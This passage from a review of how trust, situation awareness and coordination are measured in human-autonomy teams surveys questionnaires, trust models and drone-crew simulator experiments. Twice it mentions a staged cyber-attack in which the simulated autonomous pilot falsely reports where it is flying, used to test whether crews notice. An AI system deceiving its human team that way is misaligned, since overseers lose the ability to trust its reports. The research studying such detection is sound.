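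The timing of a trust questionnaire matters as much as its content. In *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, Guo and Yang (2020) criticise the usual practice of taking a "snapshot" of trust at the end of an experiment, because one person's trust may have been rising and another's falling when they gave the same final score.

Measuring trust twice may not be enough either. For *Understanding the Role of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2019), McNeese, Demir and colleagues ran 22 teams through ten simulated drone missions and gave them a 25-item trust questionnaire after missions 4 and 10. Trust in the autonomous pilot, secretly played by an experimenter, fell between the two questionnaires. But the last ten minutes of mission 10 included a simulated cyber-attack, in which the pilot flew towards enemy territory while denying it. Two measurements can't show whether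 trust had been declining for six missions or fell sharply in those ten minutes.

### What people do

Behavioural measures avoid interrupting people with questions. Researchers count how often someone accepts the machine's advice, checks its evidence or takes over. Experiments on automation bias rely heavily on the first measure because they test whether people accept wrong advice. Webb and Hunt add decision speed, reasoning that people who trust each other decide faster when their tasks are interdependent.

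All of these counts have more than one explanation. A pilot who never takes over from the jet may trust it, may be too busy, or may not have noticed that something is wrong with it. Checking is perhaps the most informative of the three because it takes effort, but a researcher still has to decide how much checking the situation warranted.

Webb and Hunt also describe a measure that doesn't require the person to make a decision. In one of their experiments, 22 participants each worked with two wheeled robots in a space of about 200 square metres, while ultrasound sensors tracked everyone's movements. In one condition, the researchers interrupted communications. Changes in participants' scores on Schaefer's scale correlated with how closely their movements synchronised with those of the robot they used most. Webb and Hunt hope to use this synchrony as an early warning that trust is declining.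 The sample was small and the result is a correlation, so it is too early to say whether losing trust disrupts synchrony or losing synchrony reduces trust. The method also has no obvious equivalent for a pilot and a jet flying kilometres apart.

### Two operators and one aid

Acceptance rates are easy to misread. Suppose an aid classifies 200 contacts as hostile or friendly and gets 160 right and 40 wrong. An operator who rejects a classification chooses the other one, so rejecting a wrong classification always produces the right one.

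| | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted (of 160) | 152 (95%) | 128 (80%) |
| Wrong recommendations accepted (of 40) | 24 (60%) | 8 (20%) |
| Discrimination, d′ | 1.39 | 1.68 |
| Response criterion, c | −0.95 | 0 |
| Correct final answers | 168 (84%) | 160 (80%) |

The measures d′ ("d-prime") and c come from signal detection theory, which separates how well someone can tell two things apart from how ready they are to give one answer. Call the share of right recommendations that the operator accepts H, and the share of wrong ones F. Then

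d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. A higher d′ means that the operator is better at telling right advice from wrong. A negative c means that they lean towards accepting, and a positive c that they lean towards rejecting.

Operator B discriminates better than Operator A but adds nothing to the aid's accuracy. The aid alone would get 160 right. B corrects 32 of its mistakes but also overturns 32 of its right answers, so the team still gets 160 right. A corrects only 16 mistakes but overturns 8 right answers, for a gain of 8.

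B's problem is the criterion, c. With c at zero, B treats each recommendation as if it were equally likely to be right or wrong, when four in five are right. If B kept the same d′ but lowered c to about −0.82, the best value for this aid, B would accept about 152 of the right recommendations and 20 of the wrong ones, and the team would score about 86%. B needs to know how reliable the aid is more than B needs sharper judgment. This is a matter of calibration in Lee and See's sense, although the numbers can't show whether B's caution comes from distrust, training or an order to be careful.

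The ranking also depends on treating all errors as equally bad. Suppose every recommendation is a proposal to fire. A accepts 24 wrong proposals and rejects 8 right ones, while B accepts 8 wrong proposals and rejects 32 right ones. B is the better operator if a wrongful shot is more than one and a half times as bad as a missed one.

B would score better than A on some published measures even if both kinds of error were equally serious. Srinivasan and Thomason define over-reliance as the share of wrong advice that people switch to, and under-reliance as the share of right advice that they refuse to switch to. The sum of the two is total inappropriate reliance. If accepting advice counted as switching, A would score 65% and B 40%, although A's team gets more answers right. This is because the sum weights the two shares equally, even though the aid is right four times as often as it is wrong.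 The equal weighting matters less in their own experiments, because they count only problems on which the person first disagreed with the AI, and an AI is likely to be wrong more often on those.

### Physiological signals

Sensors can record a person continuously, without asking questions or waiting for the person to make a decision. Researchers have tried to estimate trust from brain activity (electroencephalography, or EEG), heart rate, sweat on the skin and eye movements. In *Adaptive XAI in High Stakes Environments*, Fernando, Nakisa and colleagues (2025) propose combining such signals so that a machine can adjust its explanations in an emergency, when nobody has time to fill in a form, but the paper reports no experiment testing the design.

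Physiological signals track workload, stress and arousal more directly than trust. Fernando and colleagues accept this and propose to estimate trust from those states. This is risky in combat, where a pilot's heart may race because of a missile rather than the jet's behavior. Eye movements are also ambiguous, since Webb and Hunt note that people may fix their gaze for longer either when they feel secure or when they feel uncertain. Duration alone would not distinguish the two.

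Sensor-based measures of trust still rely on questionnaires. To learn which pattern of signals indicates trust, researchers have to compare the signals with another measure, usually self-report, and any faults in that measure carry over to the sensor-based one.

### Estimating trust from the machine's record

Another approach is to calculate what a person's trust ought to be from what they have seen the machine do. Guo and Yang's model does this with two running totals, α for good experiences and β for bad ones. Estimated trust after task i is

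tᵢ = αᵢ / (αᵢ + βᵢ)

After a success, αᵢ = αᵢ₋₁ + wₛ and β stays the same. After a failure, βᵢ = βᵢ₋₁ + w_f and α stays the same. The weights wₛ and w_f set how much a success and a failure count for that person. The totals α and β define a Beta distribution, a probability distribution over values between 0 and 1, and tᵢ is its mean.

A pilot with α = 60 and β = 40 has an estimated trust of 0.60. If a success counts 20 and a failure 50, one success raises trust to 80/120, or 0.67, while one failure lowers it to 60/150, or 0.40. If the pilot had ten times as much experience and the same estimated trust (α = 600, β = 400), a success would raise trust only to 0.61 and a failure would lower it only to 0.57. The model thus reproduces earlier experimental findings that trust depends on its previous level, that failures usually count for more than successes, and that trust stabilizes with experience.

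If the machine succeeds at a constant rate r, trust settles at

r·wₛ / (r·wₛ + (1 − r)·w_f)

If a jet succeeds 80% of the time, the example pilot's trust would settle at about 0.62, no matter how long the jet's record grew. Whether that is too little trust depends on whether 0.62 is meant as an expected success rate, so the problem of scales arises again.

Guo and Yang tested the model on data from 39 people who steered four simulated drones, looked for threats in the drones' images, and rated their trust after each of 100 trials. For each person, the model used the first ten ratings and then one rating in every ten. Its root mean square error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 and 0.139 for two older models, which Guo and Yang had modified to use only the drones' performance. The error rose to 0.085 when the model used one rating in every 25 trials. They did not compare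 the model with simply repeating each person's last rating, which might do quite well once trust has settled. The model did not fit "oscillators", whose ratings swung up and down throughout, or "disbelievers", who reported almost no trust whatever the drones did.

*TIP* (2023) extends the idea by including what people learn about a robot from their human teammates. This reduced the estimation error from 0.085 to 0.057 for one robot and from 0.107 to 0.082 for the other. *Improving Trust Estimation in Human-Robot Collaboration Using Beta Reputation at Fine-grained Timescales* (2024) updates the trust estimate during a task as well as at the end, and again found that failures weighed more than successes (4.54 against 3.79).

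Research from 2025 and 2026 gives mixed evidence on how accurately models predict trust. Williams and colleagues had 51 people supervise robots in a simulated search for survivors, then fitted a model of trust that can respond differently to good and bad performance. They classed about 59% of participants as "ambivalent", 33% as "pessimistic", meaning they lost trust quickly and regained it slowly, and 8% as "optimistic". In new sessions, the models fitted to each group had smaller worst-case errors than a single model fitted to everyone. For the pessimists and optimists, the group models also had smaller worst-case errors than models fitted to each individual, probably because the individual models had fitted patterns specific to one session. However, the pessimists' coefficients imply that, at a given level of trust, better performance lowers trust, which suggests the model may be describing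 a general decline in their trust more than a reaction to the robots.

*Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) treats trust as a hidden state that is either high or low. The model's estimates rose and fell with participants' own ratings, but the comparison uses medians of averages over three trials, so it is weak evidence that the model can track one person's trust from moment to moment.

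Srinivasan and Thomason ran a harder test. They tried five simple ways to estimate trust from the history of an interaction, such as the AI's accuracy over the last five problems, without asking the person anything along the way. On new participants, the estimates correlated with reported trust at only 0.25 to 0.51. None did well at identifying moments when trust was especially high or low, scoring at most 0.5 on F1, a measure for which 1 is perfect. They did not test the Beta model, but the contrast with its results suggests that trust models are much less accurate when people do not keep reporting their trust.

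Adding people's behaviour to the calculation may help, but it brings back the confusion between trust and reliance. *CRiDiT* (2026) describes a system that starts from questionnaire answers and then uses each acceptance or rejection as evidence. A pilot who accepts advice only because there is no time to check it would look more trusting. The designers also did not reverse-score the questionnaire items about privacy concerns and aversion to risk, so a more worried person starts with a higher trust score.

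### Repairing trust, or having enough of it

A machine that can estimate a person's trust can also try to change it. Most research on this has examined how to repair trust after an error, through apologies, denials, explanations or promises. Webb and Hunt judge that none of these is clearly best. Apologies work better soon after the error, and explanations work less well when the error was severe. Kalluri (2026), in *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams*, cites a study in which none of the four fully restored a robot's perceived trustworthiness after three violations.

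Webb and Hunt think repairing trust is too narrow a goal, because trust also drifts when nothing has gone wrong and some tasks need more of it than others. They propose "trust satisficing", which means keeping trust good enough for the task. The team would estimate trust during the mission, compare it with what the next task requires, and act if there is a gap. It could build trust up, dampen it with a warning if the machine is nearing its limits, or reduce the trust required by giving a person more control.

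Suppose the patrol jet has just labelled a friendly aircraft as hostile. Under a repair strategy, the jet would explain the mistake to try to restore the pilot's trust in its labels. Under satisficing, the pilot could take over identification and leave the jet to patrol, which needs less trust. Satisficing seems better when the pilot's doubt is justified, since there is then no reason to talk the pilot out of it.

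Deciding how much trust is enough is difficult. Webb and Hunt offer a framework but have not shown how to set the threshold for a real task. Trust that meets the threshold can also be undeserved. In Kalluri's computer simulation, the scenario with an unreliable robot produced the highest trust (73.2) and the lowest task success (33.4%). No people took part, so the result reflects the rules Kalluri wrote, but it illustrates how a team could meet a trust threshold while failing at its job. Any threshold would need to be paired with a check on the machine's performance.

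Srinivasan and Thomason took the more modest approach of adapting the AI's advice to participants' trust instead of trying to change that trust. When a participant's trust fell below 5 out of 10, the AI added reasons in favour of its answer. When trust rose above 8, it added reasons why the answer might be wrong. With a real language model giving the advice, participants were 68% accurate at those moments, compared with 58% for a group that did not get the added reasons. This is encouraging, but the method relied on participants reporting their trust after every problem. A pilot could not do that in combat, and the estimates that might replace those reports are still poor.

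### Trust in a machine that changes

Guo and Yang assume that the machine's ability never changes, which they list among their model's limitations. A software update can make this assumption false. Suppose the jet has succeeded at 180 of 200 tasks. With the weights used above, and ignoring the starting values, estimated trust is 0.78. An update then introduces a fault, and the jet fails ten times in a row. A sensible pilot would stop relying on the jet well before the tenth failure, but the estimate falls only to 0.71 because the earlier record outweighs the new failures.

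Most updates leave most functions unchanged. If only the identification software has changed, the pilot still has good reason to trust the jet to hold its station, and a model that discarded its history at every update would lose the evidence for that trust. The model would need a separate record for each function and a way to identify which functions an update had affected. The pilot needs the same information but may not have it.

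No current measure, including questionnaires, separates a pilot's trust in newly installed software from trust in the version the pilot already knows. If testers ask pilots about the jet after an update but before they have flown with it, the answers will reflect their experience of the old version and their confidence in the people who wrote the new one. If testers wait until the pilots have enough experience to judge the update, the pilots will already have been relying on software they had no basis to trust or distrust.

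## How shared awareness and coordination are measured

Researchers measure a pilot's knowledge of where the patrol jet is and what it is about to do separately from trust, because a trust score doesn't show it. They have fairly well-tested methods for measuring one person's awareness, but they disagree about whether a team's awareness is something its members know or something they do together.

### Three levels of situation awareness

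Endsley's model, the most widely used model of situation awareness, divides it into perception (Level 1), comprehension (Level 2) and projection (Level 3). *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* (Green, Armstrong and Mantua, 2023) applies the model to an air traffic controller. The controller sees where each aircraft is, understands where it is going and how the weather matters, and works out whether two courses will cross. The controller's next instruction changes the traffic, so the cycle starts again.

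Awareness in this sense means knowing what the task requires, not everything on the display. Researchers therefore have to establish the requirements before they can test anyone. In a goal-directed task analysis, they interview experienced operators and list their goals, the decisions each goal involves, and the information each decision needs at each level. They can then turn the list into questions. These examples are for a pilot directing a patrol jet:

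| Level | Sample query |
|---|---|
| 1. Perception | How many contacts are inside the patrol area? |
| 2. Comprehension | Is the northern contact where the schedule of friendly flights says it should be? |
| 3. Projection | Will the jet have to turn for home before the northern contact reaches the area? |

Scoring each level separately can show where awareness is poor. Green and colleagues cite an experiment in which Level 2 awareness was poorer under full automation than under partial automation or none. The questions should also cover things the operator doesn't expect. Experts take in a familiar scene quickly but may miss a detail that contradicts their expectations, such as an aircraft whose type differs from the one on the controller's flight strip.

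### Frozen simulations, timed answers and self-ratings

The Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which Endsley introduced in 1988, tests what people can report from memory. The researcher freezes a simulation at a moment the participant can't predict, hides the displays, asks questions, and checks the answers against what was happening. The score is the share of correct answers. In the flight simulator experiment in *The effect of working memory training on situation awareness*, participants turned away from the displays to answer 38 written questions over six freezes. The method can also work outside a cockpit. *Mission Command in the Age of Network-Enabled Operations* describes a military staff exercise in which a questionnaire appeared on everyone's screen twice a day. To write suitable questions, the organisers had to know in advance what would be happening at those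 times.

One objection to SAGAT is that it relies on memory. A controller doesn't need to remember an aircraft's call sign if they know where to find it on the screen. Francis Durso and his colleagues therefore developed the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), in which the displays stay visible, the task continues, and the main measure is how quickly the person answers. *Situation Awareness As a Predictor of Performance* (Durso, Hackworth and colleagues, 1999) reports a trial of SPAM with 12 air traffic control instructors. An experimenter phoned each instructor during a simulation and asked about the present ("Which has the lower altitude, TWA799 or AAL957?") or the future, such as whether two aircraft would come into conflict.

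SPAM may be biased toward calm moments, because participants can put off a question until they are less busy. It may also be more disruptive than SAGAT. *Measuring Situation Awareness*, a review of 14 earlier reviews, reports that SPAM harmed performance or raised workload in 6 of the 15 studies that used it, while none of 11 studies found such an effect for SAGAT. But SAGAT requires freezing the task, so it can't be used in a real flight. Both methods may also change the awareness they measure, since a pilot who has just been asked about fuel will probably check it again soon.

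The Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART) avoids questions about the situation altogether. Operators rate how well they understood it (U), how much attention it demanded (D) and how much attention they could supply (S). The usual score is

SART = U − (D − S)

Suppose a pilot rates understanding at 15, demand at 10 and supply at 12, for a score of 17. On a busier patrol, the demand rating rises to 16 and the others stay the same. The score drops to 11, although the pilot reports understanding the situation just as well as before.

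Most studies have found no significant correlation between SART and either SAGAT or SPAM. Part of the disagreement arises because SART's formula mixes workload with awareness. More fundamentally, people can't report what they have failed to notice. A pilot who never saw a contact may rate their understanding as highly as one who saw and dealt with it. People may also rate their awareness more highly after a mission that went well. Self-ratings therefore seem to measure confidence more than awareness.

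Confidence is still worth measuring alongside accuracy, because a pilot who has lost track of the jet will look for it only if they know they have lost it. Researchers using a method called QUASA record whether each answer is right and how sure the person is of it. In one study, participants with higher SART scores tended to be more confident in their answers and less accurate.

Green and colleagues report that, despite these problems, testers rarely measure awareness objectively in military operational tests, the last check before a system goes into wide use. Green and colleagues accept self-ratings when the aim is only to confirm that a system doesn't reduce awareness. If a system is supposed to improve awareness, they want objective measures and a comparison with the system it replaces.

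### Knowledge in heads or in interaction

A team can fail even when each member scores well on these tests. The pilot may know that the mission has moved south while the jet's software has detected an aircraft in the north, but neither can use the other's information until someone or something passes it on.

In the theory of shared mental models, a team's understanding consists of knowledge held by its individual members. Researchers divide the shared knowledge into *taskwork*, such as procedures, and *teamwork*, such as who needs to be told what. They therefore measure how much the members' knowledge overlaps. In one common method, each member judges which pairs of concepts, such as "low fuel" and "leave the area", belong together. If one pilot links eight pairs and another links seven, with five in common, they have linked ten different pairs in total, so their overlap is 50%. Researchers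 can also measure overlap with SAGAT by counting the questions that both members answer correctly.

Team members' models can overlap closely and still be wrong. For example, two pilots may both wrongly believe that the jet will fly home if the data link fails. Researchers therefore also need to compare each person's model with the facts or with an expert's model. Complete overlap isn't necessary either. *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams* (Lindley, Burlin and colleagues, 2026) points out that specialists can know different things, and even disagree, as long as they understand those differences well enough to coordinate.

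Nancy Cooke and her colleagues proposed a different theory, *interactive team cognition*, which holds that a team's thinking takes place in its members' communication and coordination. Researchers who accept this theory watch what the team does when something changes. *The Evolution of Human-Autonomy Teams in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems Operations* (Demir, McNeese and Cooke, 2019) describes simulated drone missions in which a navigator, a pilot and a photographer coordinated by text message. The experimenters introduced problems, called roadblocks, and scored team situation awareness as 1 if the crew overcame the roadblock and 0 if it did not.

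Suppose the pilot's display stops showing the next waypoint. A researcher measuring shared knowledge would ask all three crew members where the waypoint is, and might find that the navigator and photographer know. A researcher measuring interaction would give the crew a 1 only if it solved the problem, for example by having the navigator send the waypoint to the pilot. If the navigator knew the waypoint but never sent it, the crew would score 0.

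Experimenters can score how a crew handles a roadblock without stopping the task, but the score doesn't separate awareness from skill or luck. A crew may notice the fault at once and run out of time to fix it. *Measuring Situation Awareness* rejects performance as a stand-in for awareness because other factors also affect performance. Defenders of the interactive view can reply that if a team's awareness consists of its coordinated response, there is no separate knowledge to measure. But overcoming a roadblock is itself good performance, so a finding that this kind of awareness predicts performance is partly circular. Experimenters could reduce the circularity by recording who noticed the problem, whom they told and what the crew then did.

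### Finding patterns in a message log

Interactive team cognition also gives researchers a reason to study a crew's routine messages. Demir and colleagues analysed the timing of crew members' messages, but not their content. They divided each 40-minute mission into one-minute windows and gave each member a 1 for any minute in which they sent a message and a 0 otherwise. If the navigator and pilot sent messages in a given minute and the photographer did not, the crew's state was 1-1-0.

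A *recurrence* is a return to an earlier state. If the crew is in state 1-1-0 in minute 5 and again in minute 20, the analyst marks a point at (5, 20) on a grid with the minutes of the mission on both axes. If minutes 6 and 7 also match minutes 21 and 22, the three points form a diagonal line, showing that the crew repeated a three-minute sequence.

*Determinism* (DET) is the share of recurrent points that lie on diagonal lines of at least a chosen minimum length:

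DET = (sum of l × P(l) for all l ≥ l_min) / (sum of l × P(l) for all l ≥ 1)

Here l is the length of a line, P(l) is the number of lines of that length, and l_min is the minimum line length. An isolated point counts as a line of length 1.

Suppose a log produces 40 isolated points, 10 lines of length 3 and 6 lines of length 5, for a total of 40 + 30 + 30 = 100 points. With a minimum length of 2, the lines contain 60 of these points, so DET is 60%. With a minimum length of 4, only the lines of length 5 count, so DET is 30%. Analysts can therefore compare DET across teams only if they use the same minimum length for each team.

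A DET of 0% means the crew never repeated a sequence, and 100% means its communication was perfectly repetitive. Demir and colleagues interpret high values as rigid coordination and low values as unstable coordination. They expect teams to do best in between, with enough routine for members to anticipate each other and enough flexibility to respond to surprises. The best drone crews in one of their experiments matched this expectation.

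But a high DET doesn't always reflect a working routine, because silence counts as a state. In one crew, the repetition came partly from minutes in which nobody wrote anything. The values can also be hard to interpret. Demir and colleagues report a DET of 48% for a crew that performed well and 54% for one that performed badly, yet they describe the first crew, which had the lower DET, as more rigid.

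DET also depends on how often people write. If three crew members each send messages at random in half of the minutes, about 23% of the recurrent points will fall on lines of length 2 or more by chance. If each member writes in 80% of the minutes, the figure rises to about 53%, because most minutes look alike. Analysts can estimate this chance level by shuffling the order of the minutes in a log and recalculating DET. Only the difference between the real and shuffled values is evidence of order in the crew's communication.

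### Awareness in a machine

*A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Situation Awareness* attributes situation awareness to machines as well as to people, teams and whole systems. The term needs a definition that doesn't depend on experience when it is applied to a machine. When Lindley and colleagues write that an agent "understands" something, they mean only that it maintains certain representations and acts in certain ways. They distinguish between the agent's representations, human mental models, and whether the person's and the agent's actions fit together.

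By that definition, engineers could score the patrol jet on all three levels. They could compare the contacts stored in its software with the aircraft actually present, its threat labels with the aircraft's true identities, and its predicted tracks with where the aircraft went. A full test would also cover the awareness of teammates that the National Academies called for, such as whether the software has detected that the pilot is too busy to approve a request. This scoring works only if engineers can read the machine's representations, which they often can't do with learned software. A language model's answer to a question may not reflect the information that determines what it does next.

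Otherwise, researchers have to rely on behaviour. Lindley and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Seo and colleagues, who used Bayesian statistics to infer from people's actions when members of a simulated healthcare team had different mental models. To use this method, researchers must specify a model of the task and of how each teammate would act, which is difficult for an agent that can choose its own actions.

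Grimm, Demir and colleagues, in *Team situation awareness in human-autonomy teaming*, included the machine by treating the crew and its drone as one system. They calculated entropy for the crew's messages, the controls, and the drone's speed and altitude. Entropy measures how varied the system's arrangements were over a period, and is zero if the system never changed. This shows whether the people and the machine adjusted together, but not whether either had an accurate picture of the situation.

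All of these measures become harder to use when goals and roles change during the work. Lindley and colleagues at Microsoft Research studied scientific and software teams that use AI agents. They observe that written goals and plans can stay the same while their significance changes. For example, the pilot and the jet may both still have orders to protect a tanker aircraft that has already gone home. A measure of overlap based on stored information would show perfect agreement between them. Giving an agent more background material does not necessarily help either. Lindley and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Gloaguen and colleagues in which context files raised the cost of running agents without generally improving their success.

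Lindley and colleagues propose paying attention to *coordination continuity*, the extent to which collaborators keep a workable basis for acting together as the work proceeds. Teams build this basis and act on it, then their understandings drift apart and they have to rebuild it. A 2025 review by Wang and colleagues likewise describes tasks, roles and teams as changing together. Lindley and colleagues base their framework on earlier research, two studies of teams and their own experience. They have not yet tested it prospectively, and it doesn't include a score. Researchers could create one by changing the goal partway through a mission and timing how long the pilot's answers, the jet's stored goal and the jet's actions take to agree again.

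### Which measures predict performance

SAGAT has the most evidence, although much of it comes from syntheses by its inventor, Endsley. In *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness*, Endsley (2021) found that SAGAT detected expected differences in awareness in 94% of the studies that used it as intended, compared with 64% for SPAM. SAGAT's figure across all 152 studies that used it was 85.5%, which may be the fairer comparison with SPAM. She also found that the two methods predicted performance equally well, and that shared awareness, calculated from team members' SAGAT scores, predicted team performance.

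Other researchers find a weaker link between awareness and performance. A meta-analysis led by Bakdash (2021), a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, combined 678 results from 77 papers that used ten different measures. The average correlation with performance was 0.26, so awareness scores accounted for about 7% of the variation in performance. The plausible range for individual results was −0.15 to 0.60. No measure had an average correlation much above medium size, and SART's was weak. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), which covers 87 studies, is somewhat more favourable, reporting a moderate positive association.

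The way researchers select results may explain part of this disagreement. In *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020) criticise an earlier synthesis in which Endsley used statistical significance to score and select results. In a study of 12 people, a correlation must reach about 0.58 to be significant at the usual 5% level. If the true correlation is 0.26, every significant positive result from a study of that size will be more than twice the true value.

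The content and timing of questions may matter as much as the choice of technique. In Durso's experiment, controllers who were better at answering questions about the future had fewer control actions left to do at the end of the simulation, while those who were better at questions about the present had more, perhaps because they concentrated on the present and planned ahead less. The experiment had only 12 participants, so this finding is tentative and needs follow-up. *Does situation awareness add to the validity of cognitive tests?* reports that questions asked during a task improved predictions of performance beyond what a battery of cognitive tests achieved alone. When the researchers asked the same questions off line, the answers added nothing in two cases and only 2% in a third. This favours SPAM, although SAGAT is better at detecting differences in awareness.

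Awareness measures can still be useful even if they correlate only weakly with performance. A pilot may see a missile, understand the threat and still be unable to avoid it, so even a perfect measure of awareness would predict the outcome imperfectly. But given these results, a manufacturer can't show that a display improves performance just by showing that it raises awareness scores.

Lindley and colleagues cite repeated findings that link shared mental models and other forms of team cognition to coordination and performance, but much of that research predates AI teammates. The evidence on determinism and roadblock scores is narrower because Demir and colleagues' findings come from three experiments by one research group on one simulated task. *Measuring Situation Awareness* found few tools for measuring the awareness of a whole system, including its software. Most of the work it found modelled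 that awareness without measuring it directly.

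## Simulator experiments with whole teams

Demir and colleagues analysed messages from drone crews in a programme to replace one crew member with software. The US Air Force Research Laboratory built the software, known as the synthetic teammate, and the Cognitive Engineering Research Institute in Arizona tested it with human crews.

Each crew had a navigator, a pilot and a photographer, who had to work together to fly a simulated drone and photograph a series of targets. The navigator sent the pilot the next waypoint and its speed and altitude limits. The pilot and photographer agreed on an altitude and airspeed that suited the camera, and the photographer then reported whether the picture was good enough for the crew to move on. A normal mission lasted up to 40 minutes and had 11 to 13 targets. Crews started with 1,000 points and lost points for missed targets, a low rate of good photographs,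 and time spent with warnings or alarms on their displays.

Crew members communicated by text because the software handled text better than speech. In *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players*, Cooke, Demir and McNeese (2016) first compared ten human crews that typed with ten that spoke over an intercom. Recipients took an average of 10.5 seconds to open typed messages. The crews that spoke scored higher on every mission, but the difference was not statistically significant. Cockpit crews mostly talk, so results from typing crews may not fully apply to them.

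### A human pilot presented as a machine

The programme's first experiment on machine teammates tested what people do when they merely believe that a teammate is a machine. Twenty crews of three flew five missions each, and every pilot was an ordinary participant in a separate room. The experimenters told the navigators and photographers in ten crews that their pilot was a computer, and told those in the other ten that the pilot was a person working elsewhere. Because all the pilots were human, shortcomings in software could not affect the results.

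Crews had almost the same average overall score whether they thought the pilot was human (about 259) or a computer (about 256). Those who thought it was a computer rated the pilot more highly, were keener to work with it again, and reported less workload by the last mission. They also made 696 suggestions to each other, while the other crews made 511. Cooke and colleagues interpret this as a wish to control the machine, but the overall difference between the groups was not significant.

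*The Evolution of Human-Autonomy Teams in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems Operations*, a later account of the same experiment, reports that the crews who believed they were working with a machine planned less and processed targets less efficiently. Cooke and colleagues found no significant difference across all 20 crews in determinism, a measure of how repetitive a crew's pattern of messages was. The later account gives determinism as 77.6% for the crews who believed they had a machine teammate and 46% for the others, but each figure describes only one example crew.

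It is also unclear how many participants believed the story. When the experimenters later asked whether they had suspected at any time that the pilot was human, 90% of those told it was a computer said yes. The question was leading, so the true figure may be lower. The two accounts also differ on whether the comparison crews met their pilot beforehand. If they did, that alone may have made them more efficient.

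### A software pilot among human crewmates

The second experiment used the real software pilot, which ran on ACT-R, a computer model of human thinking that represents skills as if-then rules and simulates processes such as retrieving a memory. The pilot had about 2,400 rules and a vocabulary of 58,000 words, but it still had trouble with the range of messages that people naturally write. An ambiguous message could make it malfunction, so the experimenters gave its crewmates a template for writing to it.

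Ten crews had this software pilot, ten had an ordinary participant as pilot, and ten had an experimenter who knew the task well. While flying the drone, the experimenter followed a script, asking for information and passing it on when the crew would need it. All 30 crews flew five missions.

| Average result | Software pilot | Ordinary human pilot | Expert human pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team score | 293 | 249 | 398 |
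| Pilot's own score | 608 | 765 | 854 |
| Efficiency at targets | 820 | 866 | 939 |
| Observers' rating of teamwork (1 to 5) | 2.25 | 2.26 | 3.17 |
| Status updates | 14.9 | 19.3 | 25.5 |

The crews with the software pilot scored 44 points more than the all-human crews, but this difference was not significant. Cooke and colleagues therefore describe the two groups as performing equally well, although ten crews per group is too few to show that. Given the spread of scores they report, a study would need roughly 70 crews per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size. The standard of comparison was also modest, because the human pilots had learned the task that day.

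The software's score also benefited from how the researchers handled its breakdowns. In four of its 50 missions, it stopped interacting with its crewmates, even when they sent clear and timely messages. The researchers treated those scores as missing and replaced them with statistical estimates. This method is reasonable for studying teamwork with working software, but a military crew would have to complete such a mission with an unresponsive pilot.

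The software crews did significantly worse than the ordinary crews on efficiency at targets, where all three crew members had to coordinate. This measure starts at 1,000 for each target and falls by one point for every second the drone spends near the target, with a 200-point penalty for a bad or missed photograph. The 46-point gap could therefore mean 46 extra seconds at each target, or about one more failed photograph in every four or five.

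In 120 test runs with simple programs in place of its crewmates, the software had averaged 889 points on the pilot's score, more than the human pilots averaged in the experiment. With human crewmates, it averaged 608. Breakdowns may account for some of this drop, since the software's results varied far more from crew to crew than the human pilots' did. Even so, engineers who had tested the software only with those programs would have expected it to outperform the people it replaced.

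The counts published by Cooke and colleagues suggest that crews with the software pilot both offered and asked for less information. These crews offered the fewest status updates, and they asked fewer questions about one another's status (5.5 in the first mission, compared with 14.2 in ordinary crews). Cooke and colleagues conclude instead that the crews asked for information more than they offered it. The low number of updates fits that conclusion, as does the fact that these crews repeated their requests most often (0.71 times on average, compared with 0.47 in ordinary crews and 0.41 in expert-led ones), but the low number of questions does not.

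In the ordinary crews, the number of questions about status had fallen to 7.4 by the fifth mission, presumably because members were learning to supply information before anyone asked. The number stayed about the same in the crews with the software pilot, and their team score fell between the first and last missions. Only the expert-led crews improved their team score.

The expert-led crews did best on every performance measure. Their odds of overcoming a roadblock, such as the sudden addition of a new target, were about four times those of the ordinary crews and seven times those of the crews with the software pilot. The expert's better flying explains part of the higher team score, because the whole crew lost points for alarms on the pilot's display. But the navigators and photographers, who were novices in all three groups, also shared more information when they flew with the expert. The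 researchers call this *entrainment*, meaning that one member's timing gradually changes everyone else's.

The published determinism figures for this experiment are 52% with the software pilot, 34% with an ordinary pilot and 47% with the expert. They fit the researchers' expectation that the best crews fall between rigid and erratic. But like the earlier figures, each describes one example crew, not the group average.

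### Ten missions with failures

In the third experiment, an experimenter secretly played the machine pilot, imitating the software's limited vocabulary. Twenty crews each flew ten missions in two sessions, one or two weeks apart. From the second mission on, the experimenters staged two kinds of failure. In an *automation failure*, a display lost information such as the next waypoint, and crew members had to get it from someone who could still see it. In an *autonomy failure*, the pilot misunderstood a message or failed to anticipate what the crew needed. The tenth mission also included the cyber-attack in which the pilot gave false reports of where it was flying.

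Crews improved steadily at routine work over the ten missions. They scored higher, handled targets more efficiently, volunteered more information and requested less. As they gained experience, they also overcame more automation failures but fewer autonomy failures, and they did badly against the cyber-attack.

One explanation is that the failures call for different skills. When a display goes blank, everyone can see it, and a crew that has learned who holds which information can quickly replace what is missing. When the pilot misunderstands a message, crew members have to notice the mistake and keep correcting the pilot. The cyber-attack was harder still, because the crew had to disbelieve what the pilot told them. A crew used to trusting the pilot's messages may be worse at this than a new one.

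The experiment can't confirm this explanation because all 20 crews worked under the same conditions. If the later autonomy failures were harder than the earlier ones, success would have fallen even without a decline in the crews' skill at handling them. *The Evolution of Human-Autonomy Teams* also gives no failure rates for this experiment, so the size of the trends is unknown.

The paper's descriptions of two crews in the final mission are still useful. Members of the successful crew sent more messages during every failure, and the crew overcame all the failures, including the attack. The unsuccessful crew also sent more messages when a display failed, and recovered. During the autonomy failure, however, its navigator took no part in the exchange, and its photographer may not have noticed the attack.

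### Training crews for an unreliable agent

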